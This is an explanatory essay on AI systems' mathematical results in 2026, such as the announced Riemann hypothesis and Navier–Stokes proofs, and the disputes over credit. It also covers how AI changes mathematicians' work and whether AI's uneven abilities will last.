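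Before 2016, the best upper limit was slightly smaller than 3ⁿ/n. In May 2016, Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pach found a new way to use polynomials on a closely related problem. Within weeks, Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt had each independently adapted it to show that a collection without a set has at most about 2.756ⁿ cards. With 1,000 features, the old limit allowed roughly one card in 1,000, ignoring constant factors, while the new one allows fewer than one in 10³⁶.

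The proof is short, especially in a version that Terence Tao wrote soon afterwards. Call the three values of each feature 0, 1 and 2, and do all arithmetic by keeping only the remainder after division by 3. Three different cards x, y and z then make a set exactly when their values add up to 0 in every feature. Now multiply together one factor for each feature:

F(x, y, z) = (1 − (x₁ + y₁ + z₁)²) × … × (1 − (xₙ + yₙ + zₙ)²)

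F is 1 if all the sums are 0, and otherwise it is 0. So in a collection A with no sets, F is 1 only when x, y and z are the same card. Linear algebra shows that such a function can't be a sum of fewer than |A| simple pieces, where |A| is the number of cards in A and each piece is a function of one card times a function of the other two.

But F is also a polynomial of degree 2n, so when we multiply it out, every term has degree at most 2n/3 in at least one of the three cards. Grouping the terms by that low-degree part gives at most 3N pieces, where N is the number of possible low-degree parts for each card. So |A| is at most 3N. Each variable has an exponent of 0, 1 or 2, so a typical product of powers has degree around n. Few have degree 2n/3 or less, so N grows only like 2.756ⁿ.

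Gowers says this proof greatly improved on the earlier limits and used a method utterly different from anything he had thought of trying. He adds that other mathematicians rushed to find out what else they could do with the method. Among other things, they used it to rule out one family of approaches to multiplying matrices quickly.

All the tools used in the cap-set proof were old. Undergraduates learn about polynomials and linear algebra, so the proof would probably fail Epoch AI's standard of creating theory from scratch. But an idea can be new even if it uses only old tools, and almost any proof can look like a combination of known techniques if we divide it into small enough steps.

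### A strip without zeros

The results of autumn 2026 are the best evidence on both claims, and the first major result concerned the Riemann zeta function. This function starts as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s. The zeros that matter all have a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that this real part is always 1/2. If no zero has a real part above θ, the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^θ.

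In August, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found another result about the zeta function while trying. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude's paper seemed to provide one. Anthropic described the result more modestly, as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

In October, OpenAI's model proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Previously, mathematicians could only exclude zeros from a region that keeps narrowing, not from a strip of fixed width. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. The new theorem limits the error in predicting that number to roughly 10²¹, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10¹². The 199-page proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to count, for example, the primes that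 end in 3.

According to Leech and colleagues, the paper proves a new sieve (a method of filtering whole numbers) but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Number theorists who studied the proof agreed that it reused known ideas. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Mathematicians had long expected such a result to need new concepts. Frank Calegari, a number theorist quoted by Leech and colleagues, wrote that nobody had imagined proving the quasi-Riemann hypothesis without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis.

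It isn't clear how much people helped, because OpenAI did not produce this result with the standard procedure it used for most of the October release.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions. He released it only in Lean, as 175,187 files with about 17 million lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that by the next day, both Lean's checker and an independently written one had accepted the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines.

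The central idea comes from Sergei Stepanov's work in the 1960s on a similar statement about equations in finite number systems. To put an upper limit on the number of solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution, in the way that (x − 1)³ is zero three times at x = 1. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

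To carry this over to ordinary primes, Alpöge and Claude needed a substitute for the repeated zeros. They used theta lifts, a standard operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge explains that each lift imitates one repetition. For a sum over prime powers up to x, Claude suggested a chain of √x lifts, which is a million when x is a trillion. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

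Axiom Math (2026) outlines the next step in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*, a paper that extends the method. The proof puts upper and lower bounds on the size of one determinant built from the chain of lifts. The main terms of the two bounds agree, leaving a bound on how far a weighted sum over primes can stray from its expected value in one direction. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, explains that any zero with a real part above 1/2 would eventually push the sum past this bound, so there are none. A known symmetry of the zeta function then rules out nontrivial zeros with a real part below 1/2.

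Alpöge and Claude both contributed ideas. Alpöge reported combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guiding Claude to the right version of the real problem. Claude then, by Alpöge's account, did most of the difficult work and "far outpaced" its partner. Alpöge's timeline begins with a determinant from OpenAI's October release, so the proof built on an idea from another company's AI, published six weeks earlier.

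This division of labour led to a dispute over credit. The mathematician Brian Conrad told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, arguing that Alpöge was not claiming traditional credit for the proof but had discovered it almost literally, like somebody who finds the right book in a library of every possible book. After a reader objected, Calegari accepted that the comparison made Alpöge sound too passive, and admitted not knowing how to judge the achievement. If Alpöge's choice of setting removed most of the search tree, the proof is weaker evidence that Claude has the judgement Gowers described.

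Experts could say less about how new the method was, because hardly anyone had read the proof. On the day of the announcement, Tao wrote that the proof appeared to use the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and symmetric functions (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). That suggests a large synthesis of existing theory. But Pagel thinks the proof almost certainly also contains unnoticed connections between branches of mathematics, or even new techniques (*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, 2026).

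### Fluids and quantum fields

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In September, OpenAI's AI proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, proved with heavy use of AI that a flow can blow up without such a force. They and Matei Coiculescu did the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

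Tao described the strategy for the unforced Navier–Stokes equations as one of the expected paths. It looks for a flow that keeps repeating itself on a smaller and faster scale. If each stage is half the size of the one before, the equations make it twice as fast and a quarter as long. If the first stage lasts one second, all the stages together take

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds

and the speed has no limit by then. A computer first finds a flow that almost satisfies the equations. The proof then shows that an exact solution lies close by, much as we can tell that x² = 2 has a solution between 1.414 and 1.415 because x² is too small at one and too large at the other. Carrying this out was extremely difficult, but people had already chosen the method.

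Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about who chose the method for the September proof. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, but if Buckmaster is right, people had already done the most valuable narrowing of the search before the agents started.

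A similar question arises about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used the theory for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI released an AI proof of this in October, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. In its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee objects that OpenAI did not properly credit the earlier human work the proof rests on. The other half of the problem, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero (the "mass gap"), was still open in late November.

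### Old tricks and strange codes

Theoretical computer science produced one of the clearest uses of an old idea and the strongest sign of a new one, which was in OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information with so much repetition that checking a few symbols can reveal errors. Moshkovitz did not recognise the new code as either of the two that specialists normally use, and described it as a crazy recursive construction. Moshkovitz was giving a first impression on the night of the release, and still thought a proof with a more natural code might exist.

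The November proofs of VP ≠ VNP, by contrast, end with diagonalization, which Aaronson (2026) calls "the oldest trick in the book" in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Diagonalization constructs an object that differs from every item on a list. For example, given any list of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, we can make a sequence that isn't on it by choosing a first digit that differs from the first digit of the first sequence, a second digit that differs from the second digit of the second, and so on. The difficult part was an earlier "compression" step, which Aaronson considers highly nontrivial. Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs on the same day, and the techniques looked similar.

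Neither proof used Geometric Complexity Theory, an elaborate programme that Ketan Mulmuley had developed to attack a central form of this question. As with the strip without zeros, mathematicians had expected to need new theory, but there was a more direct route. Expert opinion about which problems need new theory is therefore not very reliable, even when it has guided years of research.

Combining old ideas can also be creative. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer says he found this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two October problems that "could not be farther apart". OpenAI's model had found two new uses for a known trick, and Sauer calls both solutions deeply creative.

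### Two ways to read the autumn results

One reading is that these results refute the idea that AI can solve only easier problems that happen to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that earlier results left open whether AI was solving famous problems that were easy for it. People had named the Riemann hypothesis decades in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, so nobody could say afterwards that it had been chosen to suit AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a solution around 2035. This evidence answers the objection about selection well, but it doesn't show whether the method was new.

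The other reading is that known methods can solve much more than mathematicians thought. The strip without zeros, the unforced Navier–Stokes result and VP ≠ VNP all support this reading. On this view, Epoch AI's description from July was still mostly accurate in November, but it no longer implied much of a limit, because a system that only applies known techniques can evidently solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

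Gowers's guess about pruning has held up less well. He thought that people were most likely to keep an advantage on problems with deep, heavily branching search trees. Even with only three plausible options at each step, a proof of 100 steps has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ paths, far too many to search blindly. Pagel describes AI systems that split a problem into smaller claims and prune by having some agents supervise others and abandon dead ends. Still, a system that knows most of the literature can take bigger steps, so its tree may be much shallower than a person's. It isn't clear from the autumn results how much of the systems' success came from judgement and how much from knowledge. Testing models trained on less of the literature, as Gowers proposed, would help to separate the two.

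Gowers's cap-set test is harder to apply, because some of its conditions depend on what people make of a proof later:

| Result | Eclipsed earlier results | Method surprised specialists | Others soon built on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap sets, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strip without zeros | Yes | The combination did, but the ideas were familiar | Yes, including four papers in the same release |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Claude's chain of lifts surprised Alpöge | Yes, within nine days |
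| Unforced Navier–Stokes | Yes | No, it followed an expected path | Too early to tell |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Yes | Yes, on a first reading | Too early to tell |

The Riemann proof comes closest to creating new theory. On 29 November, Axiom Math used the proof's method to prove the corresponding statement for a large family of other zeta functions. If a chain of lifts can replace repeated zeros, and if this also works on other problems, most mathematicians would consider it a new method, even though theta lifts and Stepanov's argument are both decades old.

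Gowers also wanted the new method to seem beautiful and natural in hindsight, which requires people to understand it. They have started to, and *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Plus Maths) reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof. But Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects explaining and reconstructing the ideas will probably take years. Rubinstein's own guide, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on 13 statements that it did not fully prove.

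## Proving theorems and the other work of a mathematician

Besides proving theorems, mathematicians choose questions, search the literature, check arguments, formalise them in Lean, explain them and try to understand why theorems are true. Even after Lean's checker accepts a proof, explaining it may take years.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) splits problem solving into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to accept it, and working it into the standard textbooks. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) points out that these stages begin only once somebody has a claim to prove, so they leave out where problems and ideas come from.

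The October slides *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026) call AI "extremely jagged" even within mathematics. Tao attributes its success with proofs partly to how easily they can be checked, whereas it is harder to check whether a question was well chosen or a result well explained.

| Activity | How well AI did it in late 2026 | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and posing questions | Good at listing ideas to test, with little sign of judgement about what matters | Blind comparisons with questions that people pose |
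| Searching the literature | Very good at finding papers, poor at crediting them | How often it misses a relevant paper |
| Proving | Solves some famous problems and fails on most others | Success rates on open-ended questions |
| Checking | Useful, but misses errors | Error rates on new, long proofs |
| Formalising | Very good and improving fast | How often the formal statement has the intended meaning |
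| Explaining | Better at answering questions than at organising a paper | Tests of what readers learn |
| Understanding | Helps some mathematicians, by an unknown amount | Tests of people before and after they use AI |

### Choosing questions

The most direct evidence on posing questions is a small example in *Maths with Claude*, which describes a search for a way to modify a set of numbers that would always push a certain quantity in the right direction. Claude suggested ten ways, including all those the author had already tried, and then wrote programs that found counterexamples to every one. After further rounds they had 24 ideas and had ruled out all but two.

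This was useful, but a person had chosen the goal, and a program could test each idea. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, finds that every mathematical task AI does well likewise has some way to test, compare or reject each candidate. There is no quick test for what a field should study, because the value of a question may become clear only after years of work.

Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, reports using LLMs a great deal in research but seeing little evidence that they can decide which results to build a paper around. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, quotes a comparison in which LLMs' ideas had a narrower range than those in human papers and clustered around links between existing topics. The computer scientist Amit Sahai is more impressed, writing in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026) that AI systems are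 already producing "beautiful new ideas", though this could mean new questions or new ways to answer existing ones.

### Searching and proving

Literature search is one of AI's clearest strengths. *Large Language Models in Math* (Pixton, 2026) gives an example from August 2025. Pixton suspected that every connected network has a natural space of polynomials whose dimension equals the network's number of spanning trees. (A spanning tree keeps just enough links to connect every point. A triangle has three, since we can drop any one side.) This idea is hard to look up by keyword, but an LLM almost immediately found work close to it.

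AI is worse at giving credit for what it finds. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, Calegari (2026) sees "some tremendous ideas" in OpenAI's October papers but complains that the papers violate mathematicians' expectations about attribution.

The tests that measure how often LLMs succeed at proving mostly ask for a proof, a disproof or a definite object. Many of Pixton's research questions are more open-ended, such as "come up with a good formula for X", and LLMs seemed to have more trouble with these. For example, "add them up" is a correct answer for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 is more useful. A proof checker can confirm that the two agree, but not which is more useful.

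Pixton also describes how a failed proof can waste time. An LLM produced a four-step argument. The first step contained a small observation that Pixton had missed, but the other three relied on plausible claims with sketchy or incorrect justifications. Pixton spent a few days trying to repair them before finding a better argument without the LLM. This was in August or earlier, so the strongest models of the autumn might have done better.

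### Checking and formalising

AI is already useful for quick checks. Pixton often asks an LLM whether a puzzling statement has an easy counterexample or a standard proof, since it usually takes only a glance to tell whether the reply helps.

Long proofs are harder to check. Idrissi gives a promising argument to two or three other models and then still reads it critically, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three models misses 20% of errors. If they did so independently, only 0.8% of errors would get past all three. But if 10% of errors are of a kind that no model detects, and the models miss the rest independently, about 10% will get past all three, and adding more models will barely help.

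In First Proof, ProofCouncil and Moonshot used models to criticise their own attempts, but eight of the 19 solutions they submitted still failed. They may have submitted some of the failed solutions despite the criticism, so this is only indirect evidence of how many errors the models missed.

Lean solves this problem for the steps of a proof, and AI has become very good at writing Lean. Pagel reports that the 17 million lines of Lean for the Riemann hypothesis came with only a four-page note. The second Lean proof was less than 0.5% as long as the first.

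But Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean's main library, for example, dividing by zero gives zero, so that division always has an answer. The equation 1/x = 0 then has the solution x = 0, and Lean will accept a proof that a solution exists. Collas cites a project whose members discovered midway that such a convention had changed the theorem they were proving, although every proof was valid. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

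For a short statement such as the Riemann hypothesis, confirming that the statement proved is the intended one takes far less work than checking the proof. It takes longer in fields with long definitions, where a mistake in any one definition can change the theorem.

### Explaining

Mathematicians disagree about how well AI explains. Tao finds its spelling and grammar almost flawless, but says it often dwells on trivial steps and hurries past the new idea, or even obscures it. Pixton considers AI summaries of papers dangerous because they can leave out essential conditions. Calegari calls OpenAI's October papers "atrociously written". But the topologist Michael Freedman advises mathematicians to let AI teach them everything it can about a problem. He finds it eye-opening how much existing mathematics these conversations bring up (Freedman 2026, *Mathematicians*).

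Both sides may be right, because answering questions is different from organising a long text. Even Pixton finds LLMs helpful for clearing up a particular confusion after reading a paper. First Proof's referees considered the quality of the writing when they passed solutions, so AI can also write short proofs acceptably.

Polishing a text can make it harder to learn from. When mathematicians struggle with a step, they tend to leave signs of it in their writing, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. Tao argues that these signs show readers where to slow down, and that AI may remove them and make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

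### How much faster proofs speed up research

Suppose proving takes a share f of the time on a project, and AI makes it s times faster. If nothing else changes, the new time, as a share of the old, is

(1 − f) + f/s

This is known as Amdahl's law in computing. If proving takes half of the time and becomes ten times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 55% of the old time, which is a speed-up of about 1.8. Further improvements in proving then have little effect:

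| Proving | Everything else | Time for the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | Unchanged | 55% | 1.8 |
| 100 times faster | Unchanged | 50.5% | 2.0 |
| 10 times faster | Twice as fast | 30% | 3.3 |
| 10 times faster | Takes 20% longer | 65% | 1.5 |

The last row could describe someone who saves time on proofs but has to spend some of that time checking and rewriting the AI's output.

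The pseudonymous writer dynomight estimated in October that AI made "doing math" about 50% more productive, although it often did in minutes what would have taken hours. *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026) compares this to faster planes, which don't shorten the trip to the airport. At 50% higher productivity, a project takes 67% as long as it did before. If AI made some steps 30 times faster and left the rest alone, those steps must have taken about a third of the project's original time.

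In August, Pixton estimated a gain of no more than about 15%. With the same thirtyfold speed-up, the faster steps would have taken at most about 13% of the original working time. This fits Pixton's account that AI mainly helps with coding and literature searches, which were never a large part of the work, and that the main bottleneck is Pixton's own understanding. So two mathematicians could get very different benefits from equally good systems. Neither of them timed their projects, though, and people can misjudge how much time a tool saves.

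The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same projects in the same way. As dynomight notes, if batteries cost 1% as much, we would find new uses for them. A mathematician who can get a proof in minutes might try 20 versions of a theorem, which would have taken too long before, and keep the most useful one.

Leaving out the slow steps also gets around the bottleneck, but somebody else may then have to do them. OpenAI's 719 October manuscripts would need 1,438 reports if each had two referees, as in First Proof. Tao warned in August of such "proof indigestion", in which proofs accumulate faster than people can verify, explain, referee or absorb them. Lehalle (2026) reports in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* that several journals have stopped considering new manuscripts because of automated submissions. Mollick makes a similar argument about bottlenecks in the wider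 economy.

### Theorems as a by-product

Some mathematicians argue that theorems were never the main purpose of their work. They draw on William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982. In a 1994 essay, he asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and compared measuring progress by counting theorems to printing the first 10,000 primes.

Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes a theorem from an unpublished paper. Its proof took only a few pages, and the hard part was inventing the definitions that made it easy to state. Those definitions later appeared in a 700-page book, but Bessis's reputation came from using one of them to settle a well-known conjecture. On this view, mathematicians rewarded theorems because a hard proof was a convenient sign of deeper work, but AI can now produce hard proofs without that work.

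Collas calls understanding the product of mathematics and theorems its "residue." Understanding suggests where to look for new theorems, and the search produces more understanding. If a machine does the searching and nobody absorbs what it finds, the number of theorems grows but people don't learn where to look next.

Mathematicians have abandoned fields after fast progress before. In the 1970s, Thurston proved so much about foliations, which divide a space into layers, that others left the subject within a couple of years, although it was far from exhausted. Calegari gives the example of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Interest cooled after mathematicians announced a complete classification in 1983, even though rich questions remained. The cap-set proof, however, drew people in because its method was short and easy to reuse. Many AI proofs arriving quickly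 may therefore harm a field more if they are hard to read.

Idrissi mostly agrees with Bessis but objects to treating all theorems as stand-ins for something else. Knowing that a statement is true can be very valuable even if the proof is ugly. A faster algorithm, for instance, works whether or not its users understand why. But if AI settled a question that had bothered Idrissi for years and didn't make clear why the answer was true, Idrissi would consider the work unfinished.

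### A weakness or a purpose

This argument combines a claim about AI's abilities with a claim about what mathematics is for. If AI writes confusing papers or picks dull questions, that is a weakness a test could measure. For example, some students could learn a proof from an AI's text and others from a mathematician's, and the test could compare how well each group solves new problems that use the same idea. But if the purpose of mathematics is for people to understand it, no score for AI can show whether mathematics is succeeding, because a system could write perfect explanations that nobody reads.

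A thought experiment by the mathematician Daniel Litt, about a library that holds every proof, helps separate the two claims. Nobody would need to prove anything again, but most of the library would be worthless. It would contain about 8 × 10¹⁹ theorems just about sums of two ten-digit numbers. Readers would still have to decide what to look up, and then work to understand it.

The library shows that having every proof isn't enough, but it doesn't show that people must do the rest. A machine that could also pick out the worthwhile proofs and teach them would be much more useful than the library.

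### Whether AI could learn the rest

Lehalle argues that machines can't discover meaningful new problems by themselves, because such problems lie outside what people have already modelled and a formal system can't go beyond that. On this view, any problem the system can reach is in effect already solved if answering it takes no effort. This argument may hold for a program that works only in Lean, but LLMs are also trained on physics, engineering and informal mathematics, and they can suggest new definitions. Choosing a problem also still matters when a machine can solve it, just as someone with a calculator still has to know which multiplication to do.

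In *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, Borretti (2026) predicts that AI will have better taste than people, teach better than they do and organise its own results. Borretti gives no evidence for this, but these abilities seem at least partly trainable. Tao expects AI's mathematical writing to improve considerably, and Collas knows of nothing that would stop a system from proposing its own definitions.

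A developer could train a model to explain by rewarding it when readers then solve new problems. Rewarding it when they merely like the text would be easier, but could produce the excessive polish that Tao describes. Training a model to choose questions is harder because the feedback takes so long to arrive. A developer could give a model only the mathematics known in 1990 and score its choices by what people later built on. This would teach it to predict what mathematicians came to value, which isn't necessarily what they should have valued.

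The evidence from 2026 that AI can already do these things well is thin. It consists mainly of favourable reports like Freedman's, the passing grades in First Proof and small cases like Claude's list of ideas. *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) quotes an October report by the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, which said that human expertise would remain essential for identifying promising questions and developing understanding. That too is a prediction, and it comes from an organisation that represents mathematicians.

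If the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, better AI teachers would serve that purpose. But Borretti expects that AI systems will use new mathematics directly in science and engineering, and that companies will lose to their competitors if they wait for people to understand it. AI could then be excellent at every activity in the first table while people understood a shrinking share of the mathematics in use.

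## Whether the unevenness will last

People who disagree about whether AI will stay jagged are often answering different questions. One is whether the gaps between domains, such as mathematics and running a shop, will shrink. Another is whether the gaps within mathematics will shrink. A third is whether gaps will still matter once AI's weakest ability passes human level.

Suppose AI is four standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and two below it at running a shop. If both abilities rise by one standard deviation a year, AI will match the average person at running a shop in two years, but the gap between its two abilities will still be six standard deviations. One Useful Thing describes a widely shared picture by the writer Tomas Pueyo, who thinks human ability is mostly fixed, so AI's growing frontier will eventually enclose all of it. AI may still be worse at running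 a vending machine than at other tasks, but that won't matter if it does the job better than anyone else. Someone who calls jaggedness temporary may mean only that AI will overtake people even at its weakest tasks, or may mean that the gap between its own abilities will close.

### Why gaps between domains might last

In October 2025, Toner argued that AI might keep getting better and still be bad at important things. Part of the argument is that some work is hard to score, so developers can't easily train a model on it. Toner's examples include business strategy and planning a summer of camps for several children, which requires weighing dates, reviews and their friends' choices. One objection is that a language model can act as the judge where no mechanical checker exists. That may work for the summer camps, since a parent can quickly tell a good plan from a bad one. It will work less well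 for business strategy, where even an expert judge may have to wait years to find out what was right.

Other work depends on knowledge that is hard to give to a model. One of Toner's colleagues manages grants at Georgetown University, which means using several awkward websites, knowing which guidance is out of date and knowing whom to ask for an exception. A programmer, by contrast, can paste a whole code base into an LLM's input. AI is getting better at using websites. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The knowledge about people and exceptions is harder to acquire, and Toner expects that a system built to handle it at Georgetown would need rebuilding for other organisations.

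Toner also distinguishes cooperative settings from hostile ones. Nobody is trying to make a scientist's AI assistant fail, but customers and hackers may try to trick a system on the open web, and an army's enemies have strong reasons to trick its systems. Models are becoming harder to trick, but attackers can use better AI too, so progress may not close the gap between the two settings. In a conversation with Cotra, Narayanan makes a similar point about business. A successful company needs an edge over its rivals, and an AI system can't provide one if they all use copies of it.

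Toner's last source of unevenness is the physical world. Some materials laboratories already run autonomously, since robots can mix powders and measure the results. But Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts by hand, finds out why they don't work and tries again. This is a good reason to expect a gap between physical and mental work. It is a weaker reason to expect gaps among tasks that people do entirely on a computer, though Toner points out that many jobs involve both kinds of work. An event planner can do most of the work online but will do it better after walking around the venue.

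AI may still come to do these things. Toner compares the transition to mixing hot and cold fluids, which end up at one temperature but can swirl in hot and cold patches for a long time first. Even if all the gaps close, the order in which AI acquires abilities will affect who loses work and who gains power in the meantime.

### Bottlenecks and reverse salients

Mollick adds that even a small weakness can stop AI from automating a job. One Useful Thing describes a study in which researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are thorough summaries of medical evidence. The system screened over 146,000 citations and did about 12 work-years of reviewing in two days, more accurately than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email authors to ask for unpublished data. These limits caused less than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to deal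 with them.

A bottleneck like the one in this example can prevent full automation without protecting most of the jobs. Suppose the leftover work took 1% of the original 12 work-years, or about six weeks. The reviews would still need a person, but they would take 99% less of people's time.

Some bottlenecks don't depend on AI's ability. However fast AI finds promising drugs, doctors must still recruit patients for trials, give them the drugs and monitor them. These delays would remain even if AI were better than people at everything, which is a problem for Pueyo's picture.

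Mollick's own argument also gives a reason to expect gaps to close. The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for the one technical or social problem that holds back a whole system. Companies have a strong incentive to fix such a problem, and once they do, everything it was holding back can improve suddenly. For example, AI could summarise a book well long before it could make attractive slides, because it had to build the slides by writing code. When Google's image generator became good enough in late 2025, Google's software could draw each slide as a picture instead.

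Mollick expects more sudden jumps of this kind, each leaving new tasks that AI can't do without people. That has been the pattern so far, but the argument doesn't guarantee that it will continue indefinitely. Memory is the weakness to watch, since LLMs still don't permanently learn from new tasks, and Mollick thinks this may be harder to fix than researchers expect.

### Superhuman mathematics before broad automation

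Jacob Hilton, who works on mathematical theory for AI safety, made a more specific forecast after the olympiad results of July 2025. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Hilton argues that AI could be vastly superhuman at mathematics for several years while doing worse than people at most office jobs. "Vastly superhuman" here means that, within a few hours, a system could formally prove or disprove any statement a mathematician could settle in about ten years. Hilton considered this a serious possibility within four to eight years, even if AI did not speed up AI research.

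Researchers have needed relatively little effort to build superhuman AI in areas where a computer can easily score performance, such as chess and video games. In mathematics, unlike in chess, a system can't produce useful new problems just by playing itself. Hilton thinks two things would solve this: a way to generate varied problems of gradually increasing difficulty, and reliable translation from ordinary mathematical prose into a formal language.

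One commenter objected that the olympiad systems probably did not depend on formal proofs. If developers had found a robust way for AI to check arguments in prose, the same method might work in other fields, and mathematics wouldn't stay so far ahead. Hilton replied that checking by AI is less robust than checking by people, so known answers or formal proofs would probably remain important. Hilton also expected programming tasks that are easy to check to keep up with mathematics while vaguer tasks lagged.

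Formalisation, at least, has advanced quickly. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* gives the account of a mathematician who ran a summer school in 2025 on formalising class field theory, an area of number theory. Formalising the global part of the theory seemed like a fantasy then. On 26 June 2026, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that ChatGPT, under his direction, had completely formalised the unit distance counterexample, which uses a tower of number fields from class field theory.

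Hilton also argues that the rest of the economy will be slower. Many valuable tasks need months or years of real-world feedback, and companies may take years to set up ways of collecting it. Hilton therefore finds a lag of two to five years or more quite plausible. As a check, Hilton extrapolated the revenue of AI companies, which was then about 0.01% of world output. Tenfold growth every four years would bring it to about 1% by 2033.

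That growth has come much sooner. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, almost 0.1% of world output. Hilton's calculation reaches that level in about 2029. But revenue is an imperfect measure of automation, and Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on output or employment. So far, events fit Hilton's order of arrival better than the dates.

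AI has not clearly met Hilton's standard for mathematics either. In June 2026, none of the four systems in First Proof could solve a geometry problem that had taken a mathematician only a few days. Stronger models have since proved far more famous results, but they failed on most of the open problems they tried. We don't know how many of those a mathematician could have solved in ten years.

### Weak spots that soon disappeared

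The simplest argument against lasting unevenness is that many weaknesses have already disappeared. *Hurtling through 2026*, a review of its author's predictions for the year, abandons one about video games after a few months. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in about 112,000 steps over several months of play. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished the similar Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which the author considers close to what a typical ten-year-old would need.

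But people who expect the gaps to close can easily list old weaknesses that have gone, and people who expect them to persist can always find new ones. Cotra describes a case of the second problem in the conversation with Narayanan. The entrepreneur Steve Newman proposed tracking the share of open issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that are solved by AI instead of people. Once AI can solve some kinds of issue, people will use it to clear them, leaving the ones it can't solve. AI might therefore get much better while looking permanently stuck on this measure.

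A fixed test avoids this. The best score rose from under 3% to about 41% in roughly 13 months on both FrontierMath and the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects, but the rise on the Remote Labor Index came about 11 months later.

| | Start | About 13 months later | Nine months after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Under 2% | 40.7% | 94% |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 41.3% | Not known until August 2027 |

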